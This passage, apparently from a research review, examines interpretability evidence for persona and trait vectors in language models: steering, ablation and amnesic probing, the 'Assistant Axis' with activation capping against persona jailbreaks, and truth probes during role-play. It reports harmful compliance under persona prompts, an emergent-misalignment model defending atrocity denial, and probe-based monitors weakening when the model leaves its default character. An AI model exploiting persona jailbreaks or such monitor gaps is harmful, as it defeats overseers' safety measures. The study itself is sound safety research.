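Venkatesh and Kurapath stress instead that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the original vector with a random one of the same length. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73. But geometry alone would produce a ratio of about this size. If each vector has length 1, adding a perpendicular one moves the activation by 1, while replacing one with another at right angles to it moves the activation by √2, or 1.41. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios are between 0.67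 and 0.73. Llama's ratios are lower mainly because the original vectors moved its logits more than the perpendicular ones did, and replacing an original vector also removes that larger effect.

The small differences in trait scores are also weak evidence. The paper measures them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention a d of 0.2 is small. That threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how much steering changes the scores. If steering raised formality by only 0.15 standard deviations, a vector with no effect would differ from the real one by a d of only 0.15.

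The first version scores the text by counting words typical of each style, along with features such as sentence length. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this conservative, because vectors that differ in trait score must differ in their outputs. But they want to show equivalence, and for that the score is lenient, since very different texts can contain the same number of formal words.

Some differences in the later version aren't small. For truthfulness and agreeableness, d was about 0.7 on familiar kinds of prompt, so a random output from the higher-scoring vector would outscore one from the other about 69% of the time. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier scoring of those traits. But random noise increases the standard deviation, which usually makes d smaller.

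Despite these objections, we can at least conclude that successful steering doesn't single out the vector we used if we judge steering only by a trait score. The score gives one number per output, which can't determine the thousands of numbers in the vector.

### Can extra assumptions narrow the choice?

According to the first version, identifiability can be recovered under any of four conditions: independent traits, sparse vectors, data from several environments, or consistency across layers. The later version leaves open whether constraints of this kind would recover a unique vector. In its tests on new topics and genres, the original and altered vectors still had broadly similar effects.

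Testing several prompts can narrow the set of directions that work if the model responds to different directions on each. Suppose that on one prompt the logits don't depend on the third number in the activation, and on another they don't depend on the second. Then (1, 0, 5) has the same effect as (1, 0, 0) on the first prompt, as does (1, 5, 0) on the second. Of these three, only (1, 0, 0) has the right effect on both prompts. The proof doesn't account for this because it uses a single null space for all prompts, when the difference between two equivalent vectors would have to lie in every prompt's null space. Trait scores narrow the set much more slowly than logits do, because each prompt adds only one equation and similar prompts add nearly the same one.

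A vector is sparse if most of its numbers are zero. Suppose we know only that a vector's first and third numbers add up to 1, and that its second and third do too. The vectors (1, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) all fit, and (0, 0, 1) is the sparsest. But a vector that is sparse in one set of coordinates usually isn't sparse in another, so choosing the sparsest vector works only if we have a reason to prefer certain coordinates.

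To check whether a vector is consistent across layers, researchers need to know how a vector at one layer should appear at the next. They could estimate this by prompting a model to show a trait, recording how its activations change at several layers, and looking for a vector at an early layer that reproduces the later changes. This would rule out vectors that match only in their effect on the output, but it would also carry over any artefacts of the prompt, because the vectors are judged against the prompted activations. Independence is the hardest condition to accept for character traits, because traits such as evil and sycophancy can rise together when a model is fine-tuned.

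### Predicting activations from named features

We can also compare explanations without first choosing a direction, by using an encoder, which predicts the activations from features. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, point out that encoders are common in neuroscience and test something different from ordinary probes, or decoders. An encoder measures how much of the variation in the activations a feature explains, while a decoder tests whether the feature can be predicted from the activations.

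In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) developed this into what they call an encoding probe. They use ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict activations from several sets of named features together. They then leave out one set, refit the regression and measure how much the share of variance left unexplained rises on test data. This increase is what the set contributes beyond the others.

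Suppose one number in an activation equals the length of the reply plus independent noise, both with a variance of 1, and that ratings of empathy have a correlation of 0.8 with length but are unrelated to the noise. The number then has a correlation of 0.57 with empathy, so a decoder could partly predict empathy from it. An encoding probe that predicts the number from both features leaves 50% of its variance unexplained. That share stays at 50% without empathy but rises to 68% without length. The number therefore tracks length, and empathy was decodable only because it is correlated with length. If the two features were aliased, leaving out either one would make no difference.

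Ordinary probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet Shen and colleagues found that phonetic features contributed more to the model's activations than speaker identity did. After they fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, a probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, even though phonetic features explained almost none of the variance there. In the text model BERT, grammatical features explained some variance that word meanings didn't, so probes for grammar weren't succeeding only by recognising words.

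These experiments didn't involve personas, but the method would work for them too. With a single yes-or-no label and no penalty, an encoding probe's coefficients are the difference of means. Adding reply length, refusals and prompt wording as features would give a difference of means adjusted for all three.

An encoding probe can compare only the features we list, and an unlisted feature may be responsible for a listed one's apparent contribution. Shen and colleagues also warn that a feature set's contribution depends on how many dimensions it has, so a single empathy rating would be at a disadvantage against a detailed description of the vocabulary. The measure also favours directions with high variance. Sun and colleagues found information about personas mostly in directions where activations vary relatively little, so a trait could explain a tiny share of the variance and still be important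 to the model's computation.

### What a non-unique direction can support

Claims about scores don't depend on having found the one true direction. A probe that predicts which tasks a model will choose is useful for that purpose even if another probe with different weights predicts them equally well. Scores are also a better way to compare two probes than cosines. In the first example in this section, shrinking the second number lowered the cosine between the difference of means and the best weights from 0.74 to 0.11, but the correlation between their scores within each class stayed at 0.44.

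Researchers can also make a claim about a subspace, as long as they compare directions of the same kind. Patterns and weights change differently when the coordinates change, so a pattern and a set of weights may share a subspace in one set of coordinates but not in another. If several patterns, or several sets of weights, all lie in the same three-dimensional subspace, they will still share one after any invertible change of coordinates, even if the angles between them change. Researchers can then reasonably say that the subspace contains information about the trait, without calling any one line in it the trait's direction. This is weak evidence unless the directions come from different data or prompts, because directions built from the same prompts may share artefacts.

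Finally, directions that agree on all the existing examples may disagree on new ones. A researcher with several candidates can look for replies that they score differently and check which scores match the model's behaviour. If one candidate's scores consistently match best, the researcher has a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on the method that produced it. Otherwise, the data don't justify calling any of them the model's own.

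## Does the model use the direction?

Scores along a direction can match a model's behaviour even if the direction plays no part in producing it. To test whether the direction plays a part, researchers change the activations along it while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a multiple of a unit direction v to an activation h:

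h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the earlier three-number example, the direction was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and one of the cold replies was at (1, 1, 1). Steering with α = 5 moves it to (4, 1, 5), the position of one of the empathetic replies. If the model then writes an empathetic reply, adding the direction is sufficient for empathy, at least at that strength and on that prompt.

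Ablation subtracts whatever the activation already has along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If the model stops writing empathetic replies, the direction is necessary for them. But ablation gives every activation a score of 0, which may be abnormal. The cold replies scored 1.0 and 1.4, so an ablated reply scores lower than any real one, and the output could change for that reason alone. We can avoid this by giving every activation the same typical score m:

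h′ = h + (m − h·v)v

With m = 3.7, the midpoint between the two groups, the empathetic reply at (4, 1, 5) moves to (2.38, 1, 2.84).

Either kind of intervention needs several controls:

| Control | What could otherwise explain the result |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal size | Any change that large disturbs the model |
| A coherence check | The judge gives garbled text a high or low trait rating |
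| Blinded judging | The judge knows which replies came from the altered model |
| Unrelated behaviours | The intervention changes many abilities, and the trait is only one of them |
| Held-out prompts | The layer and strength suit only the prompts that the researchers used to choose them |

For steering, "equal size" means the random vector has the same length. For ablation, the random direction should account for about as much of the activations' variance as the real one. An unmatched random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically accounts for about 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it has almost no effect and the real direction looks important by comparison.

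Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis shows why it matters to test unrelated behaviours too. They kept activations' scores on the axis within a normal range, a method they call activation capping. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without hurting benchmark performance. Without the benchmark results, we couldn't rule out that capping reduced harmful responses by making the models less capable overall.

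### Two copies of the same information

Steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even when ablating that direction has little effect. Steering Gemma along Gilg and colleagues' preference direction moved its choices from one extreme to the other, but removing the direction left almost all of them unchanged.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example of how ablating a probe's direction can fail to remove the information the probe reads. Suppose a model stores the answer to a yes-or-no question twice, as (1, 1) for yes and (−1, −1) for no, and a probe uses only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, 1) or (0, −1). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the answer from the second number just as accurately.

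The effect of ablating the first number depends on how the later layers use the two numbers. If they read only the first, the model fails even though the information is still there in the second, and if they read only the second, nothing changes. They might also add the two numbers, with the model answering yes if the sum is positive. Ablation then halves the sum without changing its sign, so the answer stays the same even though the model was using the first number. Steering still works, because adding 3 to the first number turns (−1, −1) into (2, −1), which makes the sum positive and changes the answer from no to yes. This kind of redundancy would explain the result for Gemma's preferences, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

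Language models store some information redundantly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested ablation on three tasks where the correct internal state is known at every step. In the first, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (its parity). In the second, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and in the third, how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang trained five types of small network on each task, four times each, for a total of 60 networks. Each had four layers and 128 numbers per activation.

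On the parity and ordering tasks, removing the probe's direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Researchers would usually conclude from this that a network doesn't use what the probe reads. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced above-chance accuracy by close to a third, and they would conclude that the network does use it.

Jiang then trained new probes on the ablated activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. The ablation had therefore left the information in place on all three tasks, so neither the small drops nor the large ones showed whether the networks needed it.

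The large drops are still evidence that the bracket networks used the probe's direction. Removing random directions with about the same variance caused drops of at most 0.4%, so the networks were unusually sensitive to the probe's direction. This is not evidence that they would fail without the information.

To test whether a network needs the information, Jiang recommends removing all the directions that a linear probe can use:

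1. Remove probe directions one after another, as Gilg and colleagues did, until no new probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a set limit.
2. Remove all of those directions at once while the network runs, and measure the loss of accuracy.
3. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

These are some of the results, with each drop as a share of the accuracy above chance. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer, the design most language models use.

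| Task and network | Directions removed (average) | Drop with probe directions | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordering, transformer | 96 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets, transformer | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

Networks that hardly changed when they lost one direction mostly failed when they lost the whole set. Removing 100 of 128 directions does a lot of damage whichever ones they are, as the last row shows, so the random control has to remove the same number. But Jiang matched these random sets only on number, not on variance. A stricter control would remove the directions for an equally readable property that is irrelevant to the task.

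A linear probe can score at chance even when the information is still present. Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer of one of the Mamba networks, and a new probe then scored 0.514 on parity, where chance is 0.5. The network still solved the task. Since its output is computed from that layer, the activations must still have contained the information in some form the probe missed.

Complete removal is also much harder in larger models. In two pretrained models with 768 numbers per activation, removing up to 256 directions brought the probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Persona vectors usually come from models several times wider, and removing hundreds of directions for one trait would probably damage other traits.

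### Amnesic probing

The repeated removal of directions is called iterative nullspace projection. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already used it to ask which grammatical properties the language model BERT needs for predicting words. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before they removed anything. The table shows four of their six properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy with random directions removed |
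|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases far more accurately than always guessing the more common answer, which is right 59% of the time, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used it in an earlier layer. Their result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions instead did nearly as much damage.

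As another control, they gave the model the correct labels after removing a property and retrained its final stage. If only that property was missing, the labels should repair the damage. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. Persona researchers could do something similar by giving an ablated model a trait rating and checking whether its ordinary behaviour returns.

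More recent methods remove less. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted than iterative projection, because iterative projection also makes random changes to the activations. Mean projection removes the differences between the class averages. For a yes-or-no label, that is the same as removing the difference-of-means direction.

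Jiang's objection is therefore weaker for persona vectors than for trained probes. In the two-copy example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0), so both copies disappear. In the correlated-noise example from the previous section, the best linear score had an AUROC of 0.95. Removing the probe's weights would still let a new probe reach 0.63, but removing the difference of means would reduce it to 0.5. Removing the difference of means gives the two classes the same average activation, and so the same average score on every direction.

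This holds only at the layer and token positions where researchers remove the direction, and only for replies like the ones they used to compute it. A later layer could recover the information from other tokens. The difference of means also includes confounds such as length, so behaviour could change because researchers removed those instead of the trait.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention can succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. They were concerned with patching, which gives an activation from one input the score of an activation from another:

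h_A′ = h_A + (h_B·v − h_A·v)v

Their example is a small network that outputs whatever number it receives. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work through the same network in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The network copies its input into the first and third of three internal numbers and leaves the second at 0. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so the first has no effect. An input of 1 gives internal numbers of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

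If we patch the first activation along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), using the score from the second activation, we get (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. The network ignores the first number, so the patch works only because it changes the second number, which is 0 on every normal run. The result therefore makes the direction look as if it carries the input when it doesn't. The direction would also pass a test of necessity, since ablating it turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output becomes 0.

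Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. To detect one, they split the direction into a part that doesn't change the output of the next set of weights and a part that does, then patch with the second part alone. If most of the effect disappears, they classify the original result as an illusion.

Wu and colleagues object that the test can reject a direction the network uses. The network relies on its third number, but the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also claim, mistakenly, that rescaling this part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, would make the apparent illusion larger. Rescaling restores the output to 5, but it does the same for (0.71, 0.71, 0), so the test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

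They also reject the word "illusion". In coordinates that include the disputed direction, the network computes x − x + x, where the direction supplies one copy of the input and another direction cancels it. On this view, the patch revealed a fact about the network. The arithmetic is right, but reporting only that the direction carries the input would be misleading. We would also want to know that ablating either the first or the second number alone changes nothing.

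The evidence from real models is weaker than the example. Makelov and colleagues patched GPT-2 on sentences in which it must work out which of two people receives something. In the type of layer where they reported illusions, the patches changed the name as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patches narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues think such a low success rate shows only that the search failed to find the relevant direction.

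### A scholar from the year 1500

A direction can follow a persona closely but have little influence on what the persona says. In an unreviewed November post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores also moved towards "true", but this doesn't show that the persona changed the answers by changing the model's sense of what was true.

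But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised agreement from 5% to 65%, even the largest of these reductions would lower agreement only to about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. This probe's scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for just 1% to 18% of the effect.

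This is good evidence that the answers depended little on those particular directions. The models may still have used a representation of truth, because the same information could have survived elsewhere in the activations. Training new probes after the ablation would test whether it did. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes.

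Whether a truth probe follows a persona's beliefs also depends on which statements are compared. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of 15 historical figures, including Darwin. They compared falsehoods that each figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For every persona, prompting and fine-tuning both lowered the truth scores of the believed falsehoods less than those of the rejected ones.

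But fine-tuning the model to answer in character hardly raised the probe's scores for the believed falsehoods. They rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The comparable increase in a model with emergent misalignment was 0.28, for falsehoods about historical atrocities. A probe can therefore distinguish what a character believes from what it rejects while still scoring both as mostly false. Sturgeon and colleagues measured scores and behaviour without ablating the truth direction, so their results don't show whether the model's answers depended on it.

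### Vectors with the wrong name

Even when a vector has a large and repeatable effect, that effect may not be the one the vector is named for. An informal study of Llama-3.2-3B demonstrated this with function vectors, which are extracted from prompts containing worked examples of a task. Adding the vector should make the model do the task without the examples. Here the task was to move a given number of months forward, so a shift of three turns February into May. The researchers extracted a vector for each shift from 0 to 11, using examples from all 12 months. They then repeated this with examples from only nine, six or four months.

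All the vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the examples, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had cosines of at least 0.98, and adding the vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples. Even for the worst set, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.26.

However, vectors from the six-month and four-month sets mostly made the model output a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. For the September-to-December set, 95% of the outputs were neighbouring months.

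The average accuracy hid this because a neighbouring month is the right answer for shifts of 1 and 11. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, the average would be 0.25, almost exactly what the researchers found. In 672 attempts, no choice of layer or strength fixed the faulty vectors.

The cause seems to have been a lack of variety in the examples. A prompt from the full set contained about 8.6 different months, while one from the four-month sets contained only 3. Less variety made the task easier for the model and the vectors slightly more stable, so the faulty vectors did better on two of the checks. The study covers one model and one kind of task, and we don't know how common the problem is.

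The researchers found the problem only when they looked directly at the outputs. They then devised a score that counts only the cases where the intended operation and its rival give different answers. A score of 1 means the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means it always gives a neighbour. The full set scored 0.35 and the September-to-December set −0.94.

The same comparison would work for personas. Suppose an "evil" vector actually makes a model hostile. A judge may rate hostile replies as more evil. Steering would then raise the rating, ablation would lower it, random directions would do neither, and the result would hold on new prompts. To separate the two traits, we need cases where only one is present, such as a courteous reply that helps someone cheat a relative or an insulting reply that gives sound advice. If steering mostly produces insults with sound advice, the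 vector changes the model's behaviour, but "evil" is the wrong name for it.

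## What do the tests show about personas and roles?

The name "Assistant Axis" needs the same scrutiny as the name of an "evil" vector. Lu and colleagues interpret the axis as measuring how far a model has moved from its default character. It could also track plain, professional writing, or whether the model has been told to play someone else.

### How much of a model's activity do the roles explain?

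Across the three models, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the vectors for 275 roles. But each vector averages many replies, which removes most of the variation between individual replies. On 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the role components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax, but the role components can reflect these too, because a ghost and a consultant talk about different things in different kinds of sentences. Before attributing a fifth to a third of the variance to personas, we would need to build components from differences in style or topic and measure how much they explain.

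The first component is very similar across the models, but later components differ more. Lu and colleagues measured each role's cosine similarity with the first component, and these values correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but under 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. Gemma's third component was nearly perpendicular to the other two models' third components in how it separated roles.

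The default Assistant was also near one end of the first component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other nine leading components, it was 27% to 50% of the way in. Lu and colleagues didn't use the default replies to compute the components, so this result doesn't simply follow from their method.

### Could the choice of roles create the axis?

The choice of roles can determine which difference appears as the first principal component, even when the model is the same. In a made-up example, professional and fantastical roles differ by 4 on one dimension, and all roles vary on three other dimensions with a variance of 1 each. If half of the roles are fantastical, the dimension that separates the groups has a variance of 4, which is 57% of the total, and is the first component. If only 5% are fantastical, its variance falls to 0.76, less than that of each of the other three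 dimensions, so it is no longer the first component.

The real list includes ghosts, wraiths and leviathans as well as analysts and consultants. All three models played the same roles and answered the same questions, so their agreement can't rule out an effect of the list. The models could also order the roles the same way because they trained on similar text, where stories and reports contrast ghosts with consultants. To find out how much of the agreement comes from this, we could run a separate text-embedding model on the replies and see whether it gives the same ordering.

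Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles. The first component ran from traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, with correlations between models above 0.81. Repeating the analysis with a different list gives better evidence than repeating it on another model would, although Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both lists. Dropping the fantastical and non-human roles would be a harder test.

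The map also has two vectors for at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen, one for replies fully in role and one for replies that still mention being an AI. This contrast has little to do with the choice of characters, but PCA could pick it up, which would put the default Assistant at one end. Computing the components from only the fully-in-role vectors would remove this possibility.

### Character, style or role prompt?

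Some of the results suggest that the axis tracks style. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end, both wrote mystical, poetic prose. In conversations, requests for a particular literary voice lowered the score of the next reply. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in these scores. A low score may therefore reflect only the kind of writing the user requested, such as a ghost story.

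But style doesn't easily explain how the models behaved under moderate steering. Lu and colleagues gave them 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that they normally play while saying they are an AI. As a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen, but when steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself in plain professional prose as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. The far end of the axis also doesn't seem to be the same character in each of the three models, since Qwen mostly claimed to be human, Gemma more often claimed non-human identities, and Llama did both about equally.

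We could separate character from style by varying them independently, for example with a consultant who answers in verse and a ghost who answers in checklists.

The axis could also reflect the character prompts themselves, since it subtracts replies given under those prompts from replies given under bland instructions or none. The first component can't contain that contrast, because every vector used to compute it came from a role prompt. Its cosine with the axis exceeds 0.71, so the two share at least half of their squared length, and Lu and colleagues found it about as effective for steering. The steering effects therefore don't depend on the contrast between having a role prompt and not having one.

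Scores also fell in conversations without a system prompt. They dropped most when a simulated user sought emotional support or pressed the model about its own awareness. They stayed near the default during coding and writing help. Role prompts can't explain these drops, but differences in style and subject matter could.

### What steering and capping add

Lu and colleagues tested steering on 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful request with a persona likely to comply with it. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the requests without the personas. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate substantially, mostly because the models offered harmless alternatives, and steering away raised it slightly. General disturbance does not easily explain why the two directions had opposite effects, but the increase was small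 and strong steering damaged the text.

The results give less support for reading the axis as a scale of harmlessness. In Qwen, prompts to play an angel and a demon moved the model a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards. Across many roles, the score in one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next at 0.39 to 0.52. Even the highest of these correlations leaves about three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

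Activation capping changes an activation only if its score is below a threshold τ:

h′ = h + (τ − h·v)v if h·v < τ

With a threshold of 3.7, capping raises a score of 1.4 to 3.7 and leaves a score of 6.0 unchanged. This makes it less disruptive than adding the same vector everywhere. Lu and colleagues had to cap 8 adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. The reduction of nearly 60% in harmful replies comes from the settings that did best on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, so it may be somewhat too high.

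Those layers were all in the final third of each network, while the role map comes from the middle layer. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* examined personas defined by ethical and political views and found large differences between them only in the final third of the layers. Its personas differ from Lu and colleagues' characters, but the result is a reason to check whether a map from one layer holds at another.

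### Two models reading the same text

Lu and colleagues argue that the persona map already exists before a model learns to be an assistant. They repeated their analysis on the base model from which Google made the Gemma 2 27B chat model, running it on replies that the chat model had written. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the two models' vectors for any given role had a cosine similarity above 0.99.

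Lu and colleagues somewhat overstate the similarity when they call the components nearly identical. A cosine of 0.83 is an angle of 34 degrees, and on each of the three components the two models share only three of their ten most extreme roles, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The 0.99 is less informative because, if Lu and colleagues compared the role vectors before subtracting their average, even different roles could have cosines close to 1, as with the earlier personas at (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5).

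Both models also read the same words. If the chat model writes about mist as a ghost and about budgets as a consultant, any network that distinguishes those topics will separate the two characters, and two networks with similar weights will probably do so along similar directions. The comparison shows that further training left the encoding of these replies largely intact, but not that the base model would produce the same range of characters in its own writing.

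Steering the base models avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. They then had the base models complete openings that don't specify a character, such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, both models described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious or spiritual purposes. They also described themselves as friendlier and kinder.

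A shared set of replies can't explain this, because the base models wrote their own text. The base models respond to the direction by portraying a helpful human professional. Lu and colleagues infer that the chat model's Assistant draws on such characters and acquires its identity as an AI later. A direction for professional language could have a similar effect, so this experiment is better evidence of continuity between the base and chat models than of a persona in either.

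Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors from a base model's own continuations, and these vectors also steered the finished chat model. This is further evidence of continuity between the two models, but the vectors cover four traits rather than a map of roles.

### Does a trait keep its direction when the persona changes?

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts them again while the model plays prompted personas, and finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends substantially on which persona is active. The differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they correspond to differences in how the vectors steer the model and how well they work as probes. A monitor built on the default Assistant may therefore work less well when it matters most, as the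 model moves away from that character.

The persona prompt doesn't have to be the cause. Suppose that, in the default character, activations average (2, 0) for assertive replies and (0, 0) for unassertive ones, a difference of (2, 0). If a pirate prompt adds (5, 5) to every activation, the averages become (7, 5) and (5, 5), and the difference is still (2, 0). The prompt can change the direction only if it affects the two groups differently.

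A persona might change the direction through vocabulary. If assertive pirates swear and unassertive ones don't, and swearing adds 2 to the second number, the difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2), and the cosine between the two is 0.71. The model could still be representing assertiveness exactly as before, while the pirate expresses it in different words. To test this, we could use the same assertive and unassertive replies under every persona prompt. If the direction still changed, the replies' vocabulary couldn't be the cause.

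The change might still depend on how the prompt describes the pirate, so we would also need to test several wordings of each persona. Wording alone considerably changed Noël's directions for evaluation awareness, so a difference between the pirate and the default means little unless it is larger than the difference between two descriptions of the same pirate. Creating the persona by fine-tuning would avoid the persona prompt, but fine-tuning also causes general drift.

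The same doubt applies to the preference direction that steered all six of Gemma's prompted personas. Gilg and colleagues point out that it may track compliance with the persona prompt rather than preference. On open-ended questions, steering with it could make the evil persona more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, as we would expect if it tracked compliance.

### A model's traits and human judgements

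*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compares the relationships between a model's trait directions with how people judge character. Volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales count as close if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and the correlations between all the scales form the human matrix.

The model's matrix contains the correlations between directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one direction for each scale. The model wrote replies as characters at both ends of the scale, and the direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations at layer 20. The comparison still depends on the model's output, because the activations come from text it wrote in character, but it doesn't use the model's answers to a personality questionnaire, which could simply repeat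 what people say about personality.

The human and model matrices had a correlation of 0.765 over 73,920 pairs of scales. When the researchers shuffled the scale names in one matrix, the correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, so chance can't explain the match. Near-synonyms could explain it, since any model of language would place "friendly" near "kind". To test this, the researchers grouped scales whose human ratings had correlations of at least 0.8, positive or negative, and removed every pair within a group. The remaining 58,623 pairs had a correlation of 0.708.

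The agreement could also come from the prompts, which named characters as well as traits. For example, one asked the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. The researchers had picked the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters on each scale from the human data, so scales that are correlated in that data tend to share characters in the prompts. Sharing characters could make the scales' directions similar. Shuffling the scale names can't detect this, because it also breaks the link between scales and characters.

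*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tests the effect by leaving the names out. On the 220 scales that worked with every type of prompt, the correlation fell from 0.775 to 0.635. The names contributed to the match, but most of it remained without them.

The match could still come from the wording of the replies, since cruel and unfriendly characters say similar things. A test on real dialogue suggests that wording matters. The researchers scored the quoted lines of 256 characters who hadn't appeared in the prompts, and compared each character's scores with the human ratings. The median correlation over all 385 scales was 0.328. On these lines, the directions picked up how a character talks, which isn't always what the character is like. For example, Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion.

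The study covers one model and doesn't test whether the model uses the directions. A match with human judgements is evidence that the relationships between the directions aren't just a result of which scales were chosen. But the model could have learned those relationships from text without having a personality of its own.

### Does playing a character change what scores as true?

When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer as a historical figure, its truth scores hardly changed. If adopting a persona changed a model's internal state broadly, we might expect those scores to change along with its answers. The researchers compared this fine-tuning with emergent misalignment and with Open Character Training, which trains a model to follow a written description of a character and then trains it on descriptions of itself in that character's voice.

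To measure commitment, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in truth score (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
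| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained on in-character answers stayed in character for 98.4% of questions about their identity, but usually abandoned the character's false beliefs when challenged. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model stayed in character but retracted a claim about the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light, on the grounds that the subject was beyond its competence. The misaligned model, given the same challenge, repeated its defence of Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodian cities.

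The rises in truth score aren't fully comparable because they come from different kinds of statements. For the historical figures, the statements were beliefs common in each figure's era. For the misaligned model, the rises were largest for denials of atrocities and praise for those who committed them, while scores for neutral falsehoods hardly changed. Testing both kinds of model on both sets of statements would make the comparison fairer.

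Changes in the probe don't explain the result. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, and the misaligned model's truth direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original direction, but the original probe gave an equal or larger rise. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because a character model trained on the same number of examples moved less.

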